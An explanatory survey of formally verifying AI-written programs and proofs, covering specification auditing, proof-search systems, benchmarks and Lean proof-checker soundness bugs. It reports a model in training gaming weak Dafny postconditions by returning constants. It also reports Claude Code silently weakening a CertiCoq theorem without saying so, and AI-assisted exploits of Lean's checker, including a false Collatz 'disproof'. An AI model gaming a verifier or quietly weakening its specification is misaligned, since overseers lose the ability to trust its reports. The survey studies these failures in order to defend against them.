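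One can check a specification by trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it. The full sorting specification implies that the output is as long as the input, and that any two programs that meet the specification return the same list of numbers for the same input. Neither follows if the specification requires only increasing order, because a program that always returns the empty list would meet it. One can also try to prove something that ought to be false, such as that no input satisfies the precondition. If that proof succeeds, the specification is vacuous.

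If several people or models formalise the same requirement independently, a solver can look for cases where their versions disagree. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, each formalised five times. The solver flagged 12 as open to more than one reading. For example, one rule covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, the versions all agreed. The requirements were then unambiguous, but the system may not have chosen the reading that the machine's designers intended.

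*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) goes further by combining the competing versions into one formula that describes exactly the situations where they disagree. In the dialysis example, this would be a flow of exactly 200, so the system could ask about that case.

To check whether a formal specification matches its English requirement, Amster and colleagues had one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement. A second model then compared the two English texts. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification described removing the last. The first model's translation included "last", and the second model detected the mismatch. On 3,234 test cases in four formal languages, this method scored 4 to 6 points higher than a single model given the requirement, the specification and the same list of things to look for.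 When the second model also saw the specification, the advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest model.

### An existing program as the specification

Sometimes the specification already exists. When programmers translate, optimise or reorganise working code, the new version usually has to behave like the old one, and a tool can generate that requirement automatically.

In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applied this idea to all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq. AI agents translated each statement into Lean. A tool converted the Lean version back into Rocq, and the agents had to prove the result equivalent to the original. They did this unaided for 1,237 statements, or 97%. People solved six of the remaining 39 by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would have taken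 people 2.75 years of work.

Theorem Labs did not have to write 1,276 specifications, but it did have to define "equivalent". For types of data, the definition can require a reversible conversion between the old version and the new. That requirement is too weak for logical statements, because any true statement would count as a valid translation of any other true statement. A translator could replace "my C++ compiler is correct" with "true". Theorem Labs therefore required the old and new statements to match part by part.

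The agents also had to be kept from filling in details the textbook left abstract. Suppose the book assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties. If a translation defined the real numbers as an empty set and kept those assumptions, the assumptions would contradict the definition, and any equivalence would be provable.

The method preserves whatever the original does, including its mistakes. It also gives no help with a program that has no predecessor.

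### Can a machine translate English faithfully?

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove a limit on translating mathematical English into a formal language such as Lean. Their example starts with a list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. A writer picks one, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The writer then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

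The identity is school algebra, but the text makes sense only if nₑ exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, nₑ does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 give a solution for every n.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, if k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every such polynomial whether nₑ exists, even with a perfect solver for the halting problem. They use a known way to turn any program into a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. nₑ then exists if and only if the program runs forever on some input. A halting solver could check the inputs one at a time, but that search never ends if the program halts on all of them, and the proof shows that no other way of using the solver works for every program.

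More elaborate definitions make the question harder, with no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI can always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists.

Like Turing's theorem, this one concerns a single method that must answer every case. A translator may still handle any particular text, or ask the author when it is unsure. It can also write the hidden assumption into the statement, as in "if nₑ exists, then (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1". That statement is true for every polynomial, so the translator doesn't need to find out whether nₑ exists. Bastounis and colleagues would not count this translation as faithful when nₑ does not exist, because they hold that the text then has no faithful translation. For a specification, though, making a hidden assumption explicit is an improvement.

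The theorem also does not apply to a person who reads the formal statement directly, since that person has nothing to translate, but the reader can still misunderstand the statement. Bastounis and colleagues show a Lean version of their example that defines nₑ with the library function sInf, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For x₁ + x₂ − n, Lean therefore sets nₑ to 0 and accepts the identity. A reader who knows how sInf treats empty sets understands exactly what Lean has proved, without solving an undecidable problem, but other readers may think Lean has shown that nₑ exists.

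Length is often a bigger obstacle. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes seconds to read. But according to Buzzard's post on Xena, the theorem statement in the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. A successful proof gives no such support to an incomplete program specification, because leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier.

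Bastounis and colleagues also compare OpenAI's written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with its Lean version, and find that some intermediate steps differ. This matters to mathematicians checking whether the written argument is correct, but much less for software, where any valid proof that the program meets its specification is enough.

### Aims without a formal statement

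Some aims are hard to formalise only because the notation is too narrow. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 larger Python tasks. It failed on 22 of them with every tool, because the required changes did not affect anything that preconditions and postconditions can describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. A formal specification could require such changes by describing the program's text.

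Other aims have no known formal statement, such as that a summary be fair, that an error message be helpful, or that a machine not harm people. Developers can still prove related properties. For example, they could prove that an email assistant never writes to an address outside an approved list, and leave the tone of its messages to human judgement. It is riskier to prove a substitute and treat it as the real aim. For example, a summary can be proved to mention every person in the original and still be misleading.

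Even when an aim can be formalised, someone has to make choices that the request left open. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations count as a single step, and whether the program can run out of memory. A client may never have considered these questions.

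### When one system writes both the specification and the proof

If two people separately write a program and its specification, a misunderstanding by one of them will often make the proof fail. If one model writes both and misreads the request, the program and the specification may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. In SWE-Proof, the agent's own specifications failed the audit on 92% of the issues it did not resolve, compared with 51% of those it did. Difficult issues probably caused both failures, but the specifications were still less reliable on the unresolved issues, where they were most needed.

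Training can make this worse if developers reward a model whenever the verifier accepts its work, because the model can then earn reward by exploiting weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model in training exploited weak Dafny postconditions by returning constants. Those specifications came with the tasks, but a model that writes its own can make them arbitrarily weak. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for specifications with trivial clauses, such as a postcondition of "true". This rule catches only obvious cases and would miss the sorting specification that accepts an empty list.

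Having other models review the specification helps only if they notice the mistakes. In 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined that book and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

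It is safer for someone other than the model writing the program to write or approve the specification, and to finalize it before the model starts. The review also depends on what the reviewer sees beforehand. When Amster and colleagues first showed the original requirement to the model that described the specification, the method's accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3 points.

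## How AI systems find proofs about code

Once a specification is fixed, an AI system has to find a proof that the checker accepts. Current systems usually need several attempts. They write a proof, run the checker, read the errors and try again.

### The loop

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a system that works this way in Dafny. It starts from a problem in English and a formal specification, and each round goes as follows:

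1. A language model writes the program along with its invariants, termination measures and lemmas (smaller statements proved along the way).
2. Ordinary code checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file. It also rejects commands that tell Dafny to accept a statement without proof.
3. Dafny tries to verify the file. If it fails, it reports which statement it could not prove and where, sometimes with values that make the statement false.
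4. Another model looks for tricks that the second step would miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.
5. If the attempt failed, the first model receives it again with the feedback and a running summary of lessons from earlier rounds.

Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny. AxDafny, with up to 20 attempts per problem, verified 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt. The team also used DafnyBench, a set of 782 finished programs with the invariants and other hints removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough hints for verification in 68.5% of cases in one attempt and in 92.7% with AxDafny's loop. Most of that gain came in the first five rounds.

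Many of the verified contest programs were too slow to use. Breen and colleagues compiled to Python the 127 programs that solved easy and medium problems, then ran them on the contest's tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, though none gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python is part of the reason, but the specifications also didn't require the programs to be fast, and a slow algorithm is often easier to verify.

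### One proof, two failed attempts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use the example of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. One program keeps the largest number so far, m, and compares it with each remaining number in turn:

```
largest(first, rest) = scan(first, rest)

scan(m, empty list)    = m
scan(m, y then others) = scan(max(m, y), others)
```

On the list 5, 3, 4, the program computes scan(5, [3, 4]), then scan(5, [4]), then scan(5, []), which is 5. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. A proof would normally use induction, which means showing that the claim holds for the shortest lists and that it holds for longer lists whenever it holds for shorter ones. An AI system might need three attempts to find such a proof.

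In its first attempt, the system assumes that "largest" is correct for shorter lists. For the list 5, 3, 4, this assumption covers the shorter list 3, 4, where the program computes scan(3, [4]). But on the full list the program goes on to compute scan(5, [4]), which the assumption doesn't cover. The checker reports an unproved statement about "scan" with a different starting value.

The error suggests a lemma about "scan" with any starting value, so in its second attempt the system tries to prove that "scan(m, ys) is at least as large as every number in ys". When ys is y followed by others, the program computes scan(max(m, y), others). By assumption, the result is at least as large as all the others. It must also be at least y, but y is now part of the starting value, which the lemma doesn't cover. The checker reports that this part of the proof is missing.

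On its third attempt, the system strengthens the lemma: scan(m, ys) is either m or a number in ys, and it is at least as large as m and every number in ys. For an empty list, the result is m, so the lemma holds. For a list that starts with y, by the assumption with starting value max(m, y), the result is either max(m, y) or one of the remaining numbers, so it is m or a number in ys. The result is also at least as large as max(m, y) and each remaining number, so it is at least as large as m and every number in ys. The lemma therefore holds for every list, and setting m to the first number in the input list and ys to the rest gives the specification.

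The second lemma was true but too weak to prove by induction. The stronger lemma was easier to prove because it provided a stronger induction hypothesis. The checker showed where each attempt failed, but the system had to come up with the stronger lemma itself.

### Whole proofs, trees and smaller lemmas

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask for the whole proof many times and keep any version that passes. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 427 Lean tasks from three benchmarks: Verina (189 introductory programming tasks), CLEVER (161 problems) and AlgoVeri (77 classical algorithms). With 128 tries per task, the best general model, GPT-5.3 Codex, solved 23.6% of CLEVER and less than 20% of each of the others.

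Tree search builds a proof one command at a time. Each partial proof is a branch, and a scoring rule picks which branch to extend next. BFS-Prover-V2, a model trained for this kind of search, solved 23.8% of the 427 tasks.

Goedel-Code-Prover instead splits the theorem into lemmas, splits the hardest of those again, and starts proving the lemmas only after it has finished splitting. It solved 62.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The finished proofs used 8 to 17 lemmas on average, and the longest ran to 680 lines.

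The system filters out bad splits before trying to prove the lemmas. It first requires a checked proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem. This check doesn't catch false lemmas, which can imply anything. For example, a lemma stating that a list is empty and also has positive length implies every theorem but can never be proved. The system therefore also tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if any lemma fails. At least one lemma failed in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

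Splits that pass get a score for how much simpler they make the problem. If d(G) is the number of logical and programming operators in the theorem G, the score is

max(1 − D/d(G), 0),

where D is a smoothed version of the largest operator count among the lemmas. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. Without smoothing, D would be 8 and the score about 0.56. Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but on Verina the score separated the theorems that the system went on to prove from the rest quite well.

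Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in these comparisons did not get the same amount of computation. Some of Goedel-Code-Prover's lead probably comes from its ability to read error messages and revise its proofs, which most of its rivals could not do. On Verina, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems by writing whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split the theorems first, but the second method also allowed revision.

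A strong general model may not need any of this machinery. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a Lean checker and a search tool for Lean's mathematical library, and had it work on each of 423 tasks in one long conversation. With up to 50 calls to the model per task, it solved 95.0%. Yao then built tree searches in which one copy of the model chose strategies and other copies tried them. The first version passed on partial proofs but not the history behind them. It solved 67.8%, and its copies spent much of their time looking up the same library lemmas again. When the copies inherited the full history, the search solved 88.2%, still less than the single conversation.

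The hardest tasks involved arithmetic on very large numbers. The tree search solved more of them at moderate budgets, but the single conversation finished ahead, with 87.1% solved against 72.6%. Of the 54 hard tasks that the single conversation solved, it solved 22 between the 20th and 30th calls. Yao suggests that the model may have stuck with its first strategy for too long and then found a better one.

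### Planning the program with its proof

If the system also writes the program, it can choose one that is easy to verify. For example, the largest number in a list is the larger of the first number and the largest of the rest. A program written that way calls itself on the rest of the list, so the first attempt above would have succeeded without a lemma about starting values.

In P³, the model sketches several plans before writing any code. Each plan includes an algorithm, the invariant or lemma that connects it to the specification, and the library results the proof will use. The model picks the plan that seems easiest to prove, then writes the program and proof from it. If small repairs keep failing, it goes back and changes the plan.

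Li and colleagues compared P³ with a plain agent and with one that finished the program before starting the proof. They also tried an agent that planned the program but was not allowed to think about the proof. Every agent could use the Lean checker, and on Verina and AlgoVeri each had to follow an instruction about the algorithm or its speed, which rules out very slow solutions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7:

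| Benchmark | Plain agent | Program, then proof | Program plan, then proof | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 68.8% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri | 39.0% | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

P³ also beat the plain agent and the program-first agent with the other three models. The differences are modest. On AlgoVeri, for example, P³ solved six more tasks than the program-first agent. Each agent also had only one run per task. But P³ came first in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, which would be surprising if planning made no difference.

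Lean4Commit0 is the closest of the three to ordinary software. Li and colleagues built it from 108 open-source libraries, and each task covers several functions that must work together. One task models the settings of Fabric, a tool for running commands on remote computers. If a program sets a value, looking it up should return that value, and a high-priority setting should override an earlier low-priority one. A program that ignores priorities and returns whatever was set last would also satisfy both properties. Agents that planned each function separately often could not prove statements about how the functions interact.

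### The checker's verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can score proofs automatically, giving 1 to those it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. A persuasive but invalid argument also gets 0.

On hard theorems, though, every attempt may fail, and the model can't learn from attempts that all get a reward of zero. Goedel-Code-Prover avoids this by using its score for splits as the reward, since one split can score higher than another even when neither leads to a finished proof. It learns to write the proofs themselves by imitating accepted ones, either its own or, when it fails, a stronger model's. Lemmas from successful splits also become training problems, which gives the model easier ones to practise on.

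Reinforcement learning contributed little in this case. In a single training run, it raised the solve rate on Verina tasks by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points with the same search budget. Most of the model's skill came from the search procedure and from imitating about 432,000 examples generated by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

A reward from a checker is only as good as the specification being checked. The model that returned constants to satisfy weak Dafny postconditions was rewarded this way. Models can also try to pass the checker without a real proof, and whether that works depends on the checker and its settings.

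### Why scores range from 7% to 95%

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, give a much bleaker picture than Yao. They tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with Verus as the verifier. GPT-5.5 had the best score on each of these tasks:

| Task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Write the program from an English description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from an English description | 57.16% |
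| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Write all three from an English description | 6.76% |

One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, and Verus accepted its proof. But the postcondition required only that the result have two entries, so the attempt rightly failed. GPT-5.5 wrote a much better specification, but Verus rejected its proof because it did not connect the fact that the list was sorted to the loop invariant.

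The models had one attempt at each task and never saw an error message from Verus. Syntax errors were the most common reason for a failed proof, and a verifier would have pointed those out at once. Another 36% of GPT-5.5's failures on the proof task came from changing the program or specification, which the rules did not allow. When Xie and colleagues let it repair its proofs on a sample of 200 problems, its score rose to 48.5%. Yao's results show a similar effect:

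| Test | What the model had | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest sample, GPT-5.5 | One attempt | 10.5% |
| | Ten separate attempts | 20.5% |
| | Ten rounds of repair | 48.5% |
| Yao's 423 tasks, GPT-5.4 | Five attempts with error messages, but no extended reasoning or library search | 24.6% |
| | Reasoning, library search and 10 calls | 60.3% |
| | The same with 50 calls | 95.0% |

The way Xie and colleagues built VeriContest also suggests that the low scores are due in large part to the set-up. They wrote proofs for 91 problems by hand and used a coding agent for the other 915. The agent ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier model than GPT-5.5, but it had example proofs, feedback from Verus and human help when it got stuck. They dropped any problem still unsolved after about 40 minutes, so the benchmark contains only problems that this combination could solve.

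Proof scores depend on the difficulty of the problems as well as the set-up. Yao's tasks were in Lean, and many were simpler than contest problems. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5's proof score fell from 30.4% on the easiest Codeforces problems to 3.7% on the hardest.

Scores on the same benchmark are also not always comparable. Verina supplies programs for its 189 tasks, but Goedel-Code-Prover found counterexamples for 23 of them, showing that those programs do not meet their specifications. No system can prove those programs correct, so a system that must use the supplied programs can score at most 87.8%. Yao's agent scored 96.3% on Verina, presumably because it wrote its own programs. The agents in the P³ experiment also wrote their own programs but had to follow the instructions about algorithms, and the plain GPT-5.5 agent solved 72.0%.

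These models all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. So their single-attempt scores are a poor guide to what a current agent can prove with a checker and time to use it.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

Most benchmark proofs are short. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a much longer one. It concerns CertiCoq, which compiles Rocq programs in a series of passes. One pass names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), then compute f(a)". The task was to prove in Rocq that this pass doesn't change what programs do.

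Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct, in 5,294 lines. One of them had started a proof for this pass but given up. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, could read the finished proof. It first tried to complete the abandoned proof and got stuck. It then started again, using the finished proof as a template, and produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours, sometimes working for hours unattended.

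The humans wrote almost none of the proof. They set the order of work, explained some of the reasoning in English and reviewed the results. At the end, Paraskevopoulou fixed two commands by hand. Nobody logged the human hours, so the comparison with several months is rough. The experts also had to invent the proof technique that the model later reused.

Some of the model's difficulties resembled those in the list example. Its first version of the main theorem did not cover code that might run after the translated fragment, so the theorem was too weak to use in its own induction. The model corrected it after a human pointed this out. Later, it wrongly assumed that two variables could never be the same, and the proof needed an extra case.

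A more worrying problem arose with programs that run forever. The earlier proof relied on the translated program taking at least as many steps as the original, but here it can take fewer. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original and two in the translation. The model found this counterexample and explained it in a comment, but it also removed the step requirement from the theorem without saying so, which made the theorem easier to prove. The change was noticed only during work on the final theorems. The finished result covers only programs that terminate.

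Rocq could not have caught the change to a weaker theorem, because that theorem was true and its proof was valid. AxDafny guards against this kind of change by checking that the original specification is still in the file, but this only works if somebody has set the specification in advance. In the CertiCoq project, the model was writing theorem statements as well as proofs.

### When the program changes

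Programmers often rewrite working code, and a proof about the old version may not work for the new one. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made 458 altered versions of Verina programs and proved in Lean that each behaved exactly like the original. Then they tested whether the old proofs still worked on the new programs.

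Suppose a function f returns the remainder when n is divided by 10, and a programmer moves that calculation into a new function g, which f then calls. The results are the same, but replacing f with its definition now gives "g(n)" instead of the calculation, so a proof that begins with this replacement may fail at its next step. After changes of this kind, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs that come with Verina still worked. The figures for three specialised proof-writing models were 13.3% to 26.8%.

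On the tasks that had both model and human proofs, the models' proofs also survived more often across all types of change. That comparison covers only 21 to 25 short programs, and the human proofs weren't written to withstand changes. The models were open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they had solved no more than 16.4% of Verina in five attempts.

A broken proof is usually only a nuisance, because the checker rejects it and the programmer knows to fix it. The fix may be small. Mandiga and Li took 139 proofs that had failed after code was moved into a new function, and repaired 109 of them by adding that function's name to an existing step. Valid proofs of the same theorem also varied a lot in how well they survived code changes, so a system that generates several could keep the most robust one.

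## Proof checkers and what must be trusted

An AI system that writes proofs can be unreliable as long as the program that checks them is reliable. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this arrangement to cryptography, where one party supplies a certificate and another checks it. In summer 2026, however, strong AI models found bugs in Lean's proof checker that made it accept false proofs.

### Two designs

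Lean and Rocq store each finished proof as a proof term, an expression that a checker can read without knowing how anyone found it. This Lean theorem states that if A and B are both true, then so are B and A:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The second line is the proof term, a function that takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns its two parts in the opposite order. Since h.2 proves B and h.1 proves A, the result proves "B and A", as the theorem requires. If a language model wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would reject the proof because the first part would prove A, not B. Anyone can export a proof term to a file and recheck it with a different checker, written by other people in another programming language.

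HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle follow a design that comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. As Paulson explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Milner designed the programming language ML so that a proof assistant could protect its checker from the rest of the program. An ML programmer can define a type of data and specify the only functions that may create it. In an LCF-style system, the type is "theorem" and the functions are the rules of logic. Proving the same theorem takes five calls:

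```
t1 = assume(A ∧ B)           A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B
t2 = second_part(t1)         A ∧ B ⊢ B
t3 = first_part(t1)          A ∧ B ⊢ A
t4 = join(t2, t3)            A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A
t5 = discharge(A ∧ B, t4)    ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A
```

The right-hand column shows the theorem that each call creates, with any assumption to the left of the ⊢ sign. The last call turns the assumption into an "if". An AI system can call these functions in any order, but it has no other way to create a theorem, so the worst it can do is fail or prove something useless. Once t5 exists, the system can discard the steps that led to it. This saves a lot of memory but normally leaves no record of the steps for a second checker to read.

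### The trusted base, layer by layer

Whichever design a proof assistant uses, a checked theorem depends on several things besides the proof:

| Layer | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Statement | The theorem and the definitions it uses mean what the reader thinks they mean |
| Axioms | The starting assumptions do not contradict one another |
| Logic | The rules never lead from true statements to a false one |
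| Proof checker | Its code applies those rules correctly |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | They run the checker's code as its authors intended |
| Operating system and hardware | They do not corrupt the checker's memory or its results |

(The runtime is the supporting code that a program needs while it runs, for example to allocate memory.)

Relying on a theorem about software also means trusting that the formal semantics describes the programming language correctly, and that the program's compiler, runtime and processor behave as the semantics specifies. These may be different from the ones used for the checker.

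### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that the halving and tripling procedure described earlier reaches 1 from every starting number. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. The official checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The disproof exploited a bug to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the disproof had nothing to do with the conjecture itself. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found the bug and used it playfully to help launch his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat.

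*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a bug involving inductive types, which are types of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build them. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is "nested" because it mentions trees inside a list. The official checker converted nested definitions into simpler ones, but some expressions dropped out during the conversion before the checker had examined them, so a meaningless expression could go undetected.

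Nanoda did check the expressions that the official checker skipped, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it accept some invalid ones. The false proof put one of these invalid expressions where the official checker would skip it.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

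On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

The false proof relied on metaprogramming, which lets a file run its own code while Lean processes it and send definitions straight to the checker. It could not have been written as ordinary Lean text, because the part of Lean that reads source files would have detected the meaningless expression. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. He argued that the checker has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

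### The bug hunt

AI agents have sometimes tried to get around weak checks instead of doing the task, so a checker for their proofs has to resist deliberate attacks as well as catch honest mistakes.

Lean's developers had already fixed another bug in the checker on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). That bug could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the checker, so it did not affect people who exported a proof and rechecked it separately. The Collatz bug was more serious because, as the developers acknowledge in their notes on the fix, it could be exploited even against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

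After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the official checker and found more bugs. In the postmortem of 1 August, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught them all and that the developers had fixed them all. The search continued, and the Lean release notes of 21 August describe further problems in several layers of the trusted base.

One concerned how the checker decides whether two expressions are equal. Its test is reliable when it returns "yes", but it sometimes returns "no" for expressions that are equal. To save time, the checker grouped expressions that it had found to be equal, then treated any two members of a group as equal. This is valid for mathematical equality, but with this test it meant that the checker could return "no" for two expressions and later return "yes" for the same two, depending on what it had processed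 in between. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use this inconsistency to prove a contradiction, but Nanoda rejected both.

In another case, however, both Nanoda and the official checker accepted a false proof. The official checker had incorrectly determined whether an expression was a proposition, so it skipped a restriction on what can be extracted from a proof. The developers believe that lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, does not have this bug.

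There was also a bug in Lean's runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the count could overflow, like the sum in the summation loop. This could corrupt the official checker's memory, and an attacker could have used the corruption to get a proof of a contradiction accepted. Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime. The developers also began requiring a newer version of the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions gave wrong results in rare cases.

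De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on 24 August. His *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional checkers, including con-leche, which has a machine-checked proof of consistency. A single command now rechecks a project with all of them and also runs a version of the official checker that stops when it detects memory corruption. The Lean FRO plans to let users build a project without the official check, then choose a checker to validate the result.

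### Are independent checkers worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who first developed Isabelle, objected to Lean's whole approach on 30 July, before the bug hunt. He compared storing proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed, and nanoda had just missed one.

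De Moura in effect replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two separate programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. His report that nanoda caught the bugs found next also largely answers Paulson, since an independent checker rejected false proofs that the official one had accepted. But Selsam found those bugs by looking for them, so this is weaker evidence than if nanoda had exposed a false proof that people believed.

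A second checker also helps more if it is more independent of the first. The checker lean4lean, whose handling of inductive types was adapted from the official checker, had the same Collatz bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, helps by running many checkers on the same files, including some they should reject.

Paulson is also right that stored proofs are a burden. Rechecking ordinary projects takes a modest amount of time. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that lean4lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. But de Moura says the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million.

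Paulson also objects that too much of Lean's logic sits inside the checker. In set theory, or in the simpler type theory behind the HOL systems, one can construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction, because it happens outside the checker. Lean builds inductive types into the checker itself, and that is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson says that several bugs in Rocq had a similar cause. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

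The bug hunt seems to support this objection, since several of the August fixes again concerned inductive types. Lean's developers are now moving somewhat toward Paulson's view. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler checkers, and Breitner has written a tool that translates inductive types into simpler forms. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's attacks on the equality test.

It is unclear whether people would notice a false proof that passed every checker. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. One thinks it will, because training models to pass Lean's checks will teach some of them to cheat in ways that are hard to see. The other expects an attack to need conspicuous code and to look strange under Lean's inspection tools,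 though he worries about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof.

### Proved code and running code

Even a perfect proof checker does not verify the runtime that executes the checked program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent searched lean-zip for bugs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on code it knew to be verified.

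The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. It made nearly 106 million runs in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which could write past the end of the memory it had allocated.

When a program allocates an array, the Lean runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the requested size is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the total wraps around to a small number, and the runtime allocates far too little memory. The proofs about lean-zip depended on the runtime working correctly, as do proofs about every other Lean program.

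The agent also made lean-zip crash by giving it a tiny archive that listed an enormous size for the file inside. The code that reads archives used that size without checking it and tried to allocate more memory than the machine had. Nobody had proved anything about that part of lean-zip. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual file.

A mismatch between proved and running code can even produce a false theorem. Lean lets a proof settle some questions by compiling code, running it and using the result as a fact. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's definition in Lean gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and the contradiction gave a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last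 Theorem. The proof checker worked correctly. The proof had added the compiled code's result as an axiom, which appeared in Lean's list of the theorem's axioms.

### Questions to ask about AI-written Lean

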